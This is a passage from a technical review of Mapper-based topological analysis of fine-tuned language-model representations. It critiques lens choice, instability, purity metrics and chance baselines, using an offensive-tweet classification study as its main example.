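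The argument fails for the gaps between nodes, because Mapper compares two points only if their lens values fall in the same interval. The earlier example of two inputs in the plane shows this if the lens is the horizontal coordinate and the intervals are [−1, 0.2] and [−0.2, 1]. In the base model, the inputs fall in different intervals, so Mapper never compares them and draws two isolated nodes, even though they are close enough to count as joined. After the 90-degree rotation, both have the lens value 0 and Mapper joins them, which looks like a merger. After the vertical move, Mapper still draws two isolated nodes, so it misses the real separation.

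Two points are an extreme case. In dense data, other points usually lie between them, and a generous overlap between bins lets those points connect the two. Representations with hundreds of dimensions may well be too sparse for that. Researchers can check a reported split into separate components by measuring the shortest distance, in the full space, between points in different components. If that distance is below the clustering radius, the bins probably caused the split.

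### How much freedom the settings leave

*Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* (Alvarado, Belton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user with enough freedom over Mapper's settings can get any chosen graph from any dataset that has at least as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined. The construction assigns at least one data point to each edge and gives each node a bin containing the points of all its edges. Two bins then share a point exactly when the chosen graph has an edge between their nodes. Each bin counts as one cluster, so distances between the data points don't affect the graph.

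Alvarado and colleagues admit that one version of this result is contrived, since its lens takes values in the target graph itself. A second version needs only three numbers per point. *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data* (Belton and Schnider, 2026) studies the more usual case of a single number per point, for data in the plane. If each interval overlaps only its immediate neighbours, edges can join only adjacent bins, so the graph can't contain a loop with an odd number of nodes. Mapper can still produce any tree from any set of points in general position that is at least as large as the tree, if the user can choose the clustering from a broad family modelled on DBSCAN and similar methods.

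These proofs show that a graph's shape is weak evidence when nobody knows how its maker chose the settings. They use bins and clusterings tailored to a target, so they don't show that ordinary settings produce arbitrary graphs.

In a more realistic case, Loughrey and colleagues searched for a lens that would reveal a group with unusually good survival in gene-expression data from 1,027 breast cancer patients. They tried 1,000 random lenses of each of three types, and every type gave at least one graph with such a group. The groups held 51, 21 and 49 patients, and none included any of the three patients in the group from their hand-made graph. Some of these groups may be medically real, but a search through thousands of lenses for a pattern is likely to find one by luck. They name overfitting as a problem for future work.

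*Differentiable Mapper For Topological Optimization Of Data Representation* (2024) reports that even small changes to the settings can alter the graph considerably, and that earlier automatic tuning methods did not tune the lens. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing graphs over a range of settings and confirming any finding with other methods. Rair and colleagues, who also acknowledge this sensitivity to settings, compared six lenses in their study of offensive tweets.

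### Measuring instability

In *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms*, Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019) measure how much Mapper's output would change with a fresh sample. They label each point with the set of clusters that contain it. To compare two outputs, they match the clusters within each bin as closely as possible, then take the share of points whose labels still differ as the distance. Instability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the expected distance between outputs from two independent samples of the same size.

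To estimate Mapper's instability from one dataset, a researcher splits the data into k parts and runs Mapper k times, leaving out a different part each time. The researcher then measures the distance between each pair of outputs, using only the points included in both runs, and averages these distances.

Belchí and colleagues tried this on 5,000 noisy points from two concentric circles, using 17 bins with 35% overlap and varying the clustering radius. Instability fell at radii of 0.06 and 0.09, where small spurious components vanished and both circles remained visible. It spiked just above 0.1, when the inner circle lost detail, and again around 0.32, when the inner circle disappeared from the graph. It rose a final time around 0.45, as the two circles merged. They suggest measuring instability over the whole range of settings and choosing settings where it is low, since high instability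 tends to occur where the graph changes structure.

A stable graph can still be wrong. The single bin in the circle example always gives one node, so its instability is zero, but the graph doesn't show the loop. Low instability rules out only one explanation for a feature, that it appeared because of which points happened to be sampled.

Instability also depends on how many points each bin holds. In further experiments, it fell as the sample grew and rose as the number of bins increased. With 3,000 inputs, 50 intervals and 50% overlap, a bin would hold about 118 points if the lens values were evenly spread. Because they rarely are, the bins at the extremes may hold only a few points, so small nodes at the ends of a graph are especially suspect.

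The theory assumes that the points are independent draws from one probability distribution and that each bin has a unique best clustering. Under these and some milder conditions, instability tends to zero as the sample grows. Separate tweets or documents may be close to independent, but several words from one sentence are not. It is also hard to verify that a bin has a unique best clustering. Researchers can still compute the instability estimate despite both problems, which makes it one of the more practical checks for a fine-tuning study.

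### Automatic tuning and confidence regions

Carrière and colleagues compare Mapper with an ideal graph, the Reeb graph, which merges points that have the same lens value and are connected through points with that value. The Reeb graph of a circle, with height as the lens, is a loop. They prove that Mapper's error is at most the interval length plus twice the amount the lens can change over the clustering radius. The error is in lens units, so loops and branches that span a larger range of lens values are more trustworthy.

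This guarantee requires that the sample be dense relative to the clustering radius, that the radius be small relative to the curvature of the underlying shape, and that linked points differ in lens value by less than the width of an overlap. The rotated circle did not meet the last condition until the overlaps were wider.

The same result gives a way to choose the settings automatically:

1. Draw a random subsample and find the point in the full data that is farthest from it. That distance becomes the clustering radius. (In their experiments, Carrière and colleagues averaged it over 100 subsamples.)
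2. Find the largest difference in lens value between two points within that radius.
3. Fix the overlap, for example at 40%, and divide the difference by it to get the interval length.

The user still chooses the lens.

Carrière and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate confidence regions. They resample the dataset with replacement 100 times, rebuild the graph each time and measure how far its features move. A loop or branch that is small compared with this movement may be an artefact. In data on 145 people from a diabetes study, two branches passed this test at the 85% confidence level. They also tested 72 photographs of a toy duck taken from different angles, each represented by 16,384 numbers. Mapper found the loop that the rotation should produce, but the bootstrap could not confirm it. A feature that fails the test may therefore be real, especially when the data has few points and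 many dimensions. Carrière and colleagues say they have not proved that the bootstrap is valid for Mapper. A method they did prove valid needs so much data that it gave very wide regions even with 10 million points.

Their assumptions are stricter than those of Belchí and colleagues. The points must be independent draws from a smooth, bounded, lower-dimensional surface, and pieces and loops may appear or vanish at only finitely many lens values. The overlap must also be below 50%, so the theory does not cover the common setting of exactly 50%.

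Nobody appears to have tested these assumptions on language-model representations, and there are reasons to doubt them. Words from the same sentence aren't independent, and text is discrete, so the representations need not lie on a smooth surface. The norm lens meets one requirement, because a vector's length can't change by more than the distance the vector moves. But if the surface has ten dimensions, halving the worst-case error takes roughly a thousand times as many points. On such data, an "85%" region is best read as a rough indication of stability.

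### Mapper on fine-tuned language models

Rathore and colleagues built TopoBERT to follow three small language models, BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and BERT-Tiny, through fine-tuning. One task was to classify the meaning of prepositions, and another was to label the grammatical relation between two words. The lens was always the norm, which had worked well on image models. The default settings, tuned by hand, were 50 intervals with 50% overlap.

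For BERT-base on the preposition task, the graphs of layers 9 and 12 began as one large chain of nodes with mixed labels and scattered single nodes. After 176 updates, they consisted of separate chains, most with a single label. Layer 1 hardly changed. Rathore and colleagues used entropy to score each node's purity, from 0 for an even mix of labels to 1 for a single label.

They ran several checks:

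- A numerical distance between graphs confirmed that the later layers changed more than the early ones.
- t-SNE plots also showed tighter, better-separated classes after fine-tuning.
- Some of the findings held for RoBERTa-base or for the grammar task.
- The purity of the nodes nearest to an unseen example helped predict whether the model would classify it correctly. These predictions had higher precision than assuming that every answer was right, which was true of about 80% of them.

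Average purity at layer 9 had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on unseen examples over the course of training. However, both quantities rose early and then levelled off, and any two such curves correlate. The prediction for individual examples is better evidence, because it compares examples at the same stage of training. The t-SNE plots also help a little because they don't depend on the norm lens, though they can exaggerate clusters.

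The main article reports no comparison with other lenses, no resampling of the points, no repeat with another training seed and no random baseline for purity. Its conclusion that labels separated in the later layers is plausible, since several kinds of evidence agree. But the number and arrangement of the chains come from one lens and one set of hand-tuned bins.

Comparing two such graphs by eye is also difficult, because drawing software may put the same cluster in different places. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) builds both graphs from the same inputs and links nodes that contain the same inputs. A user can then see whether a cluster persisted, split or merged, for example between epochs 2 and 6 of fine-tuning BERT-base. The tool uses the same settings for both graphs, including the norm lens, DBSCAN, 50 intervals and 50% overlap.

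Using identical Mapper settings removes one source of false differences, but it doesn't guarantee equal resolution. The clustering radius is a fixed distance, so lengthening the vectors can be enough to split clusters. If the vectors' lengths change unevenly, points also move between bins, because the lens is the norm. Repeating the comparison on centred and rescaled vectors, and with a different lens, would help separate these effects from a real reorganisation.

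Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues add a different kind of check in *Explainable Mapper*, a tool for exploring word representations in language models. Its Explanation Agent uses a language model to propose what the words in a node or chain have in common. A Verification Agent then tests the proposal with perturbations, small deliberate changes that shouldn't invalidate a sound explanation. They applied the tool to five models and two datasets, and it reproduced known linguistic patterns in BERT. The verification guards against inaccurate descriptions of a cluster but doesn't test the cluster itself, which could be described accurately and still disappear under another lens.

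Explainable Mapper also offers a version without a lens, called ball mapper. It covers the cloud with balls of a fixed radius and joins any two that share points. On the twelve-point circle, balls of radius 0.6 centered on every other point give a loop of six nodes, and rotating or shifting the circle doesn't change the graph. The radius and placement of the balls still affect it. Yan and colleagues focus on the classical version because it has stronger theory and more established use. For a before-and-after comparison, though, the ball version would be an easy way to check whether a reported change depends on the lens.

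## Repeating one comparison under many lenses

A Mapper graph depends on its lens, so repeating the analysis with other lenses helps test whether a result holds. Rair and colleagues did this for RoBERTa-Large, before and after they fine-tuned it to detect offensive tweets. They found the same trend under six lenses and concluded that it was not an artefact of any one of them. That conclusion is mostly right, but it applies mainly to the labels. The pieces of the graph became more uniform in their labels across the lenses, while the number of pieces was much less consistent.

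### The tweets and the graphs

The tweets come from MD-Offense, a dataset that Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) describe in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It contains 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five American annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority decided its label. About 31% of the tweets are labelled offensive.

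To choose tweets for MD-Offense, Leonardelli and colleagues ran five BERT classifiers over the tweets they had collected, then sent annotators equal numbers of tweets on which three, four and all five classifiers agreed. All five had agreed on about 92% of the collection, so MD-Offense contains far more borderline tweets than ordinary Twitter traffic does.

Rair and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three passes through the training tweets. For each test tweet, they took the final-layer vector that the classifier takes as input. They built separate graphs for the 1,292 tweets on which all five annotators agreed, the 909 on which four agreed and the 856 on which only three agreed. The unanimous and the most disputed tweets are enough to show how the lenses compare.

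Each graph used 40 intervals with 30% overlap. The researchers clustered the tweets with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts to local density and so needs no fixed radius. They measured distance by the angle between vectors and set the minimum cluster size to 2, so two similar tweets are enough to make a node. They rescaled all lens values to between 0 and 1. Together, these choices keep the graph the same if fine-tuning lengthens every vector by the same factor, which solves one problem with earlier Mapper studies.

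The bins are fairly small. If lens values were evenly spread, each bin would hold about 28 of the most disputed tweets. A bin where the values are sparse would hold far fewer.

### Six lenses and three scores

Each lens turns a tweet's vector x into one number. In the table, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average vectors of the non-offensive and offensive training tweets, u₁ is the first principal component of the training vectors, and r is a random vector of length 1.

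| Lens | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Class centroid | x·(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ | Position along the line between the class averages |
| First principal component | u₁·x | Position along the direction of greatest variance |
| Eccentricity | Largest value of 1 − cos(x, xᵢ) over training tweets xᵢ | Angular distance to the farthest training tweet |
| Norm | ‖x‖ | Length of the vector |
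| Two random directions | r·x, with a different r for each | Position along an arbitrary line |

Rair and colleagues scored the graphs in three ways. **Component purity** measures how uniform a component is:

CP = Σ mᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the number of tweets in node i of the component, and mᵢ is the number of those that carry the component's most common label. Label purity uses human labels, and prediction purity uses the model's predictions. **Edge agreement** is the share of edges whose two nodes have the same majority label. **Majority match** is the share of components in which the most common human label is also the most common prediction.

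For example, suppose a component has two nodes. One holds six tweets, five of them offensive, and the other holds five tweets, all offensive. Three offensive tweets belong to both. The formula counts these three twice and gives 10/11, or 91%. The component has eight distinct tweets, seven of them offensive, so the true share is 87.5%. The difference matters because the purity tables report the percentage of components that pass a 90% threshold.

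That percentage also gives a pair of tweets the same weight as a component of 500. Very small components can easily be pure by chance. Of the unanimous test tweets, 21.1% are offensive, so two drawn at random have the same label 67% of the time. A graph that breaks into many tiny pieces can therefore score well without much structure. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026) makes the same point about the silhouette score, which may be high only because Mapper has split a continuous shape into compact fragments.

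### Results under the six lenses

Label purity and edge agreement rose after fine-tuning under all six lenses, including the two random ones, and rose least for the most disputed tweets. Rair and colleagues show this comparison in charts, but their purity tables cover only the fine-tuned model, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

The next table shows the percentage of components that pass the 90% threshold under each lens after fine-tuning. Its last column gives the percentage of the most disputed tweets that HDBSCAN discarded as noise, before and after fine-tuning.

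| Lens | Label-pure, unanimous tweets | Label-pure, most disputed | Prediction-pure, most disputed | Discarded, most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class centroid | 82.9 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 20.1 → 26.6 |
| First principal component | 89.8 | 42.5 | 97.5 | 20.7 → 26.0 |
| Eccentricity | 66.7 | 28.6 | 100.0 | 10.0 → 3.8 |
| Norm | 83.3 | 15.4 | 100.0 | 21.3 → 5.6 |
| Random 1 | 95.2 | 36.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 → 7.8 |
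| Random 2 | 72.7 | 26.3 | 94.7 | 2.2 → 6.3 |

On average across the lenses, 98.0% of components were prediction-pure on the most disputed tweets and 99.5% on the unanimous ones. Rair and colleagues infer that the model classifies whole regions at a time. They also describe the fine-tuned space as "modular", with each class spread over several disconnected regions.

Some of these percentages come from very few components. The norm lens's 15.4% corresponds to 2 out of 13, and no smaller number of components gives that percentage. According to the caption of the lens-by-lens table, majority match there covers only pure components, which is narrower than the formula. The same graph's majority match of 50% could therefore be one match out of two. Averaged over the lenses, majority match on the most disputed tweets was 77.7%, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points.

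One comparison in the article is also easy to misread because the text and the caption disagree. The text contrasts a base model, whose labels on the most disputed tweets are noisy and fragmented, with a fine-tuned model that has smooth regions. According to the caption, both pictures show the same graph of the fine-tuned model, coloured first by human label and then by prediction. They show that the model's predictions are more uniform than the annotators' labels within each region, but they don't show what fine-tuning changed.

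### Other settings, other lenses, other models

Rair and colleagues varied the number of intervals from 10 to 90 and the overlap from 10% to 90%, using the first random lens and the unanimous tweets. Distinct regions merged with 10 or 20 intervals, and the graph broke into many isolated pieces with 80 or 90. Overlaps of 10–20% also fragmented the graph, and overlaps above 50% added spurious edges.

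They chose 40 intervals and 30% overlap by inspecting the graphs. This is a reasonable way to get a readable picture, but the sweep doesn't show whether, at other settings, purity still rises after fine-tuning. The result could also have influenced the choice of settings. This is a concern because Alvarado and colleagues proved that suitable settings can produce any graph.

The number of intervals can greatly affect Mapper's output. Sen and colleagues ran Mapper on a rolled-up sheet with one hole, using a lens under which the correct graph has one loop. Mapper found one loop with 6 or 12 intervals, but 26 loops with 24 intervals and 18 loops with 40. Rair and colleagues studied components rather than loops, but in a related experiment Mapper also split the sheet into as many as nine components at the finest setting.

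As a further check, Rair and colleagues used five two-dimensional lenses, which give each tweet two numbers, with 20 intervals per axis and 20% overlap. For each lens, at least 95.9% of components were prediction-pure. On the unanimous tweets, between 73.5% and 86.3% were label-pure.

Repeating the comparison under five new lenses adds less than that number suggests. The lenses based on cosine similarity to the class centroids and on eccentricity have identical figures throughout the table. If the figures are right, the two lenses probably gave the same graphs. If one set was copied by mistake, the results for that lens are unknown. Another of the five is a UMAP layout, which relies on neighbours in the full space, much as the clustering does. The bins are also sparse, since a 20-by-20 grid has 400 cells, or about two of the most disputed tweets per cell before overlap.

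Rair and colleagues also repeated the analysis on five smaller models. The purity columns below again give the percentage of components above the threshold, averaged over the one-dimensional lenses.

| Model | Accuracy, unanimous tweets | Label-pure, unanimous | Prediction-pure, unanimous | Prediction-pure, most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 95.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 94.3 | 72.4 | 95.0 | 88.4 |
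| MiniLM | 94.2 | 73.3 | 94.5 | 83.3 |
| E5-Base | 93.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 78.3 |
| DistilBERT | 94.1 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| BERT-Base | 93.4 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 59.2 |

The article's main text describes the pattern in these models as "near-perfect prediction purity", which fits DeBERTa-Base and MiniLM on the unanimous tweets but not BERT-Base or DistilBERT. In BERT-Base, prediction purity on those tweets barely exceeds label purity (68.6% against 68.1%), and the standard deviations across lenses are 7 and 10 points. Prediction purity is higher than label purity in all six models, and the gap is largest on the most disputed tweets. Because the table covers only fine-tuned models, it can't show whether fine-tuning changed the other five in the same way.

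### What agreement across lenses rules out

Rair and colleagues conclude that their observations are "not artifacts of a particular projection or model". Their argument about the choice of projection is sound, though limited. The rise in label purity persisted under a random direction, whereas it should have vanished if it came from a chance alignment between one lens and the classes.

They are more cautious when they discuss limitations, which include Mapper's sensitivity to its settings and the possibility of overfitting. They also note that the patterns are best read as relative trends, that the scores are specific to Mapper, and that they studied one task and one dataset. They call for statistical validation and replication.

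Repeating a comparison under many lenses can't reveal an error that all the lenses share. *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims* (Topaz, 2026) gives an example from a Mapper analysis of 452 basketball players. Topaz measured the largest difference in average statistics between any two groups of players in the graph, and compared it with the same measure on random data with matching variances and correlations. The real players differed more than the random data under all 20 Mapper settings and all 51 ways of dividing up the statistics. When Topaz left out groups containing a single player, the effect disappeared in every case, because a few unusual players had produced the seemingly robust result.

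Combining graphs doesn't necessarily help either. Sen and colleagues tested a method that merges the ten best-scoring of many Mapper runs with slightly different settings. It mostly kept the rolled-up sheet in one piece, an improvement, but it found more than 40 loops in a noisy circle, which has only one.

### How different are the six lenses?

Two random directions are too few to show much on their own. If each had an even chance of showing a rise by luck, both would do so a quarter of the time. They also gave quite different results on the unanimous tweets, where 95.2% of components were label-pure under one direction and 72.7% under the other.

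The two directions are also not necessarily independent. If the variance of a cloud in 1,024 dimensions is spread evenly, the values from two random lenses have a typical correlation of only about 0.03. But a random direction picks up a little of every direction in the cloud, in proportion to how much the points vary along it. If the points vary along only one line, every random lens gives their positions on that line, apart from the scale and possibly the sign, and rescaling to the range 0 to 1 removes the difference in scale. If one line accounts for 80% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly, the typical correlation is about 0.56.

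Several studies suggest that fine-tuned classifiers are closer to the uneven case:

- *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (2019) reports that fine-tuning increases the share of variance in roughly as many principal components as there are classes. On a two-class dataset of film reviews, the first component's share grew by a factor of 1.25 and the second's shrank.
- *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) finds that BERT and RoBERTa come to rely on a few dominant directions for the task.
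- In *IsoBN* (2020), the first principal component accounts for over 90% of the variance in the classifier's output throughout fine-tuning.

The shared direction may not be the one that separates the classes. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found that a few coordinates of RoBERTa's vectors have at least five times the average variance, whatever the task or training seed. A classifier that used only the coordinate with the highest variance averaged 71.2% over five tasks, against 88.2% for the full model. Two random lenses could agree because both mostly reflect the same few coordinates, which contain relatively little information about the labels.

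The discarded tweets also suggest that the lenses fall into two families. After fine-tuning, HDBSCAN discarded more tweets under the four lenses that measure position along a line, and fewer under the norm and eccentricity lenses. The six lenses may therefore be closer to two independent checks than to six. Still, the trend appears in both families, which is better evidence than if it had appeared only under the four similar lenses.

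Using many random directions would be a stronger test. It would also help when comparing two models, because the distribution of scores over many random directions stays the same if fine-tuning merely rotates the cloud. If the rotation is Q, a lens r gives r·Qx, which equals (Qᵀr)·x, so rotating the cloud is the same as rotating the lens, and a rotated random direction is still random. With only one or two directions, a rotation could change the scores. A study could draw 100 directions, apply each to both models and report the spread of the 100 differences.

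### What all the lenses share

Rair and colleagues built every graph with HDBSCAN, using the same distance and a minimum cluster size of 2. *k-means considered harmful* (2025) shows that the clustering step can create or remove features of a Mapper graph, especially when the user fixes the number of clusters in advance. Rair and colleagues avoided fixing the number for this reason, but their minimum size admits very small clusters. Repeating the comparison with a minimum of 5 or 10 would show how much of the purity depends on them.

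Purity is calculated only on the tweets that HDBSCAN keeps. Under the centroid lens, it discarded about 12% of the test set before fine-tuning and about 24% after. Rair and colleagues suggest that the additional discarded tweets are mainly ambiguous ones near the boundary between classes. Dropping such tweets raises purity even if nothing else changes. Suppose 85 of the 100 tweets in a component have the same label. If HDBSCAN discards ten tweets, eight of them from the minority, purity rises from 85% to 92% and the component passes the threshold.

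Discarding tweets can't explain the whole trend, because purity also rose under the norm and eccentricity lenses, which lost fewer tweets after fine-tuning. But it may exaggerate the gain under the other four lenses. A fairer comparison would score the same tweets in both models, or count each discarded tweet as its own component and weight components by size.

Rair and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over three training seeds, but they took the discard figures from a single final RoBERTa-Large model. Another seed could produce a different arrangement of regions with similar accuracy. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) proposes varying the algorithm, the implementation (including the seed) and the data together, and studying all the resulting representations. Running the six lenses on the fine-tuned models from all three seeds would be a small step toward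 that.

All the lenses are applied to the final layer, where a classifier's training has the most direct effect. They also share a dataset of tweets chosen with the help of BERT classifiers, which may make it unusually hard for BERT-like models. Changing the lens can't show what the results would be in an earlier layer or on ordinary tweets.

### Are the separate regions real?

The claim that the space is "modular" concerns how many disconnected components it has. For the most disputed tweets, the percentages in the lens-by-lens table imply at least 40 components under the first principal component, 22 and 19 under the two random directions, 13 under the norm and 7 under eccentricity. Purity rose under every lens, but the number of components seems to depend heavily on the choice of lens.

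The silhouette score, which uses no lens, is 0.825 for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large vectors on the unanimous tweets. If the score was calculated with tweets grouped by class, a typical tweet is about six times as far from the other class as from its own, which looks like two compact, well-separated groups. The many smaller regions would then be divisions within those groups, and some may come from the way Mapper cuts the data into bins. Measuring the shortest full-space distance between tweets in different components would help to tell which regions come from the binning.

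Any real divisions may also come from the content of the tweets. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes an image classifier trained on five broad labels, each covering two original categories. Its final-layer vectors formed the expected five clusters, but each cluster contained two subclusters that matched the original categories. Similarly, offensive tweets about Covid-19 and about the election could form separate regions because they use different words. MD-Offense records each tweet's topic, so colouring the components by topic would be an easy way to test this. If the base model already separates the topics, fine-tuning did not create those regions.

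### Why prediction purity is partly built in

The finding that nearly all components are prediction-pure is not very surprising, because the classifier's input is the same vector that Mapper clusters. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b and labels a tweet offensive when the score is positive. If two tweets' vectors are a distance δ apart, their scores differ by at most ‖w‖δ. If one score is further from zero than that, both tweets get the same label. Any tight cluster far enough from the boundary is therefore prediction-pure, whether or not the model's computation relies on regions.

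Training strengthens this effect. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes neural collapse, in which the final-layer vectors of each class gather around their average late in a classifier's training. Neural collapse requires, among other things, balanced classes and noise-free labels. Three passes over tweets whose annotators often disagreed probably do not produce complete collapse, but they move the vectors closer to their class averages.

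Prediction purity also lacks a proper before-and-after comparison, because the base model has no trained classifier for offensive tweets. One solution would be to colour the base model's graph with the fine-tuned model's predictions. This would show whether fine-tuning sharpened groups that were already fairly pure or rearranged tweets that had been mixed together.

High prediction purity is not inevitable. BERT-Base's classifier also works from the final layer, yet only 59–69% of the model's components are prediction-pure, compared with 98% or more for RoBERTa-Large. BERT-Base's clusters may be wider relative to their distance from the boundary, or its components may chain together tweets from both sides. On the unanimous tweets, the two models differ by 31 points in prediction purity but only two points in accuracy.

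## Splitting the data into subgroups

Fine-tuning can change how a model represents some inputs while barely affecting others. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three language tasks and checked whether words with similar representations before fine-tuning still had similar ones afterwards. They found large changes on text like the fine-tuning data and much smaller ones on other text. Averaging over both kinds of text would hide this difference by showing a moderate change overall.

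An average can also hide a change completely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compared language models before and after training aimed at particular social biases. The pooled results showed no side effects on other biases, but in ambiguous contexts the models had become significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

A difference between subgroups in the fine-tuned model may also have existed before fine-tuning. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), fine-tuning left the representations of different subgroups about as far apart as they were in the pre-trained model, regardless of each subgroup's share of the training data. A study therefore needs each subgroup's score from both the base model and the fine-tuned model.

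### A pooled score can rise while every subgroup falls

Suppose a study counts the components with at least 90% label purity, separately for tweets on which annotators agreed and tweets on which they didn't, and then adds up the counts. These numbers are invented:

| Tweets | Pure components, base model | Pure components, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 16 of 20 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
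| Most disputed | 12 of 40 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Pooled | 28 of 60 (47%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |

The share rises by 11 points in the pooled data even though it falls by 5 points in each subgroup. Both models processed the same tweets, but fine-tuning split the unanimous ones into more components and merged the disputed ones into fewer, which gave the purer subgroup more weight in the total. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) also describes a milder version, Yule's association paradox, in which a relationship appears in the pooled data but in none of the subgroups.

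Rair and colleagues avoid this problem for annotator agreement because they built a separate graph for each level. One of their charts pools components from all six lenses, so a lens that produced more components after fine-tuning would count for more. But their lens-by-lens charts show purity rising under every lens, which rules out a reversal caused by pooling the lenses. They do not split the results by topic, so each graph still mixes three topics.

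### Results by annotator agreement

The purity columns give the percentage of components that pass the 90% threshold in the fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large. The ± figures are standard deviations across the six lenses.

| Annotators who agreed | Tweets | Offensive | Label-pure | Prediction-pure | Majority match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 45.1% | 31.5 ± 10.1 | 98.0 ± 2.4 | 77.7 ± 20.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 909 | 39.6% | 54.8 ± 15.1 | 98.0 ± 3.2 | 94.1 ± 12.0 |
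| 5 of 5 | 1,292 | 21.1% | 81.8 ± 10.6 | 99.5 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 3.9 |

Label purity drops steeply as annotators disagree more, while prediction purity hardly changes. Rair and colleagues take this to mean that the model imposes certainty where people are divided. They quote three tweets on which the annotators split three to two. The model was 96–97% confident about each, and it classified both of the tweets that the majority had labelled offensive as "non-offensive". With a three-to-two split, the label would flip if one annotator in the majority switched sides, so some of the low label purity probably reflects the labels rather than the representations.

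The drop in label purity also largely reflects the model's accuracy, which was 95.4% on unanimous tweets, 82.2% with four annotators agreeing and 61.5% with three. If every tweet in a component gets the same prediction, the share of tweets whose label matches that prediction is the model's accuracy on the component. When nearly all components are prediction-pure, a label-pure component is roughly one where the model is right, or wrong, on at least 90% of tweets. A model with 61.5% accuracy can't have many such components. The gap between label purity and prediction purity is real, but it adds little to the accuracy figures.

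### How often a random group is pure

Rair and colleagues do not report how many components would pass the threshold by chance. The class ratios are enough for a rough benchmark. If a share q of the tweets is offensive, the probability that ten tweets drawn at random include at least nine with the same label is

q¹⁰ + 10q⁹(1 − q) + (1 − q)¹⁰ + 10(1 − q)⁹q

The next table applies the same reasoning to other group sizes. These are calculated probabilities for random groups, not results from the study.

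| Tweets in the group | 3 of 5 agreed | 4 of 5 agreed | 5 of 5 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| 5 | 7% | 9% | 31% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 17% |

The jump between nine and ten comes from the 90% threshold. If one tweet doesn't match the rest, a group of nine reaches only 88.9% and fails, while a group of ten reaches exactly 90% and passes.

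Comparisons between subgroups are distorted most. The share of label-pure components is 50 points higher for unanimous tweets than for the most disputed ones. Because most unanimous tweets are non-offensive, random groups of ten would produce a gap of roughly 30 points, and random pairs roughly 15. Real components aren't random groups, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from the 50 points, but the 50-point gap clearly overstates how much better organised the unanimous tweets are.

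It is hard to say by how much without the component sizes. Under the first principal component, the published percentages imply at least 49 components for the unanimous tweets and 40 for the most disputed, so the components average at most about 21 and 16 tweets, respectively. An average of 16 could still mean one huge component and dozens of pairs. Under eccentricity, the 66.7% for unanimous tweets could be two components out of three.

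The difference between the subgroups is probably real, because it also appears in the Davies–Bouldin index, which uses no lens, bins or purity threshold. Higher values of the index mean worse separation, and it rose from 0.51 on unanimous tweets to 4.45 on the most disputed ones. The fall in accuracy is consistent with this.

Majority match has a similar problem. A model that called every tweet non-offensive would match the majority label in 96% of random ten-tweet groups of unanimous tweets, but in only 50% of groups of the most disputed ones (another 23% would be ties). The observed rates of 97.1% and 77.7% therefore aren't directly comparable.

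Comparisons of the same subgroup before and after fine-tuning are still mostly valid. Both models are given the same tweets with the same labels, so a group of a given size is equally likely to be pure by chance in either model, and class imbalance can't explain a rise in purity.

The exception is when component sizes change. If fine-tuning broke components of 20 unanimous tweets into components of 10, the chance level would rise from 17% to 34%. Rair and colleagues describe fewer fragmented components after fine-tuning in their pictures of the unanimous tweets under the first principal component, which suggests that components grew instead. Larger components are usually less likely to be pure by chance, so the rise in purity would be more impressive than it looks. But they give no component counts for the base model, so this is a guess based on one lens.

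Discarding tweets can also shift the benchmark. Among tweets on which four annotators agreed, the share that HDBSCAN discarded under the centroid lens nearly tripled, from 9.5% to 27.4%. If it discarded a larger share of one class than the other, the class ratio among the remaining tweets changed. Reporting that ratio for both models would show whether this happened.

### Correcting for class ratio and subgroup size

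Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off*, offers a simple correction for class ratio. It applies to overall purity, the share of items that carry the most common label in their cluster. This can never fall below the share m of the largest class, so the corrected score is

(purity − m) / (1 − m)

An overall purity of 90% becomes 0.78 for the most disputed tweets, where m is 54.9%, and 0.53 for the unanimous tweets, where m is 78.9%.

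The correction doesn't penalise splitting classes across many clusters. Splitting a cluster can never lower overall purity, and purity reaches 100% when every item is its own cluster. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) therefore advises comparing purity only between results with the same number of clusters. Tiffeau-Mayer instead pairs purity with inverse purity, which is the largest number of items from each class that share a cluster, summed over all classes and divided by the total number of items. High purity with low inverse purity means that the classes are split across many clusters. That isn't necessarily a fault, since offensive tweets may form several distinct groups, but readers should know about it.

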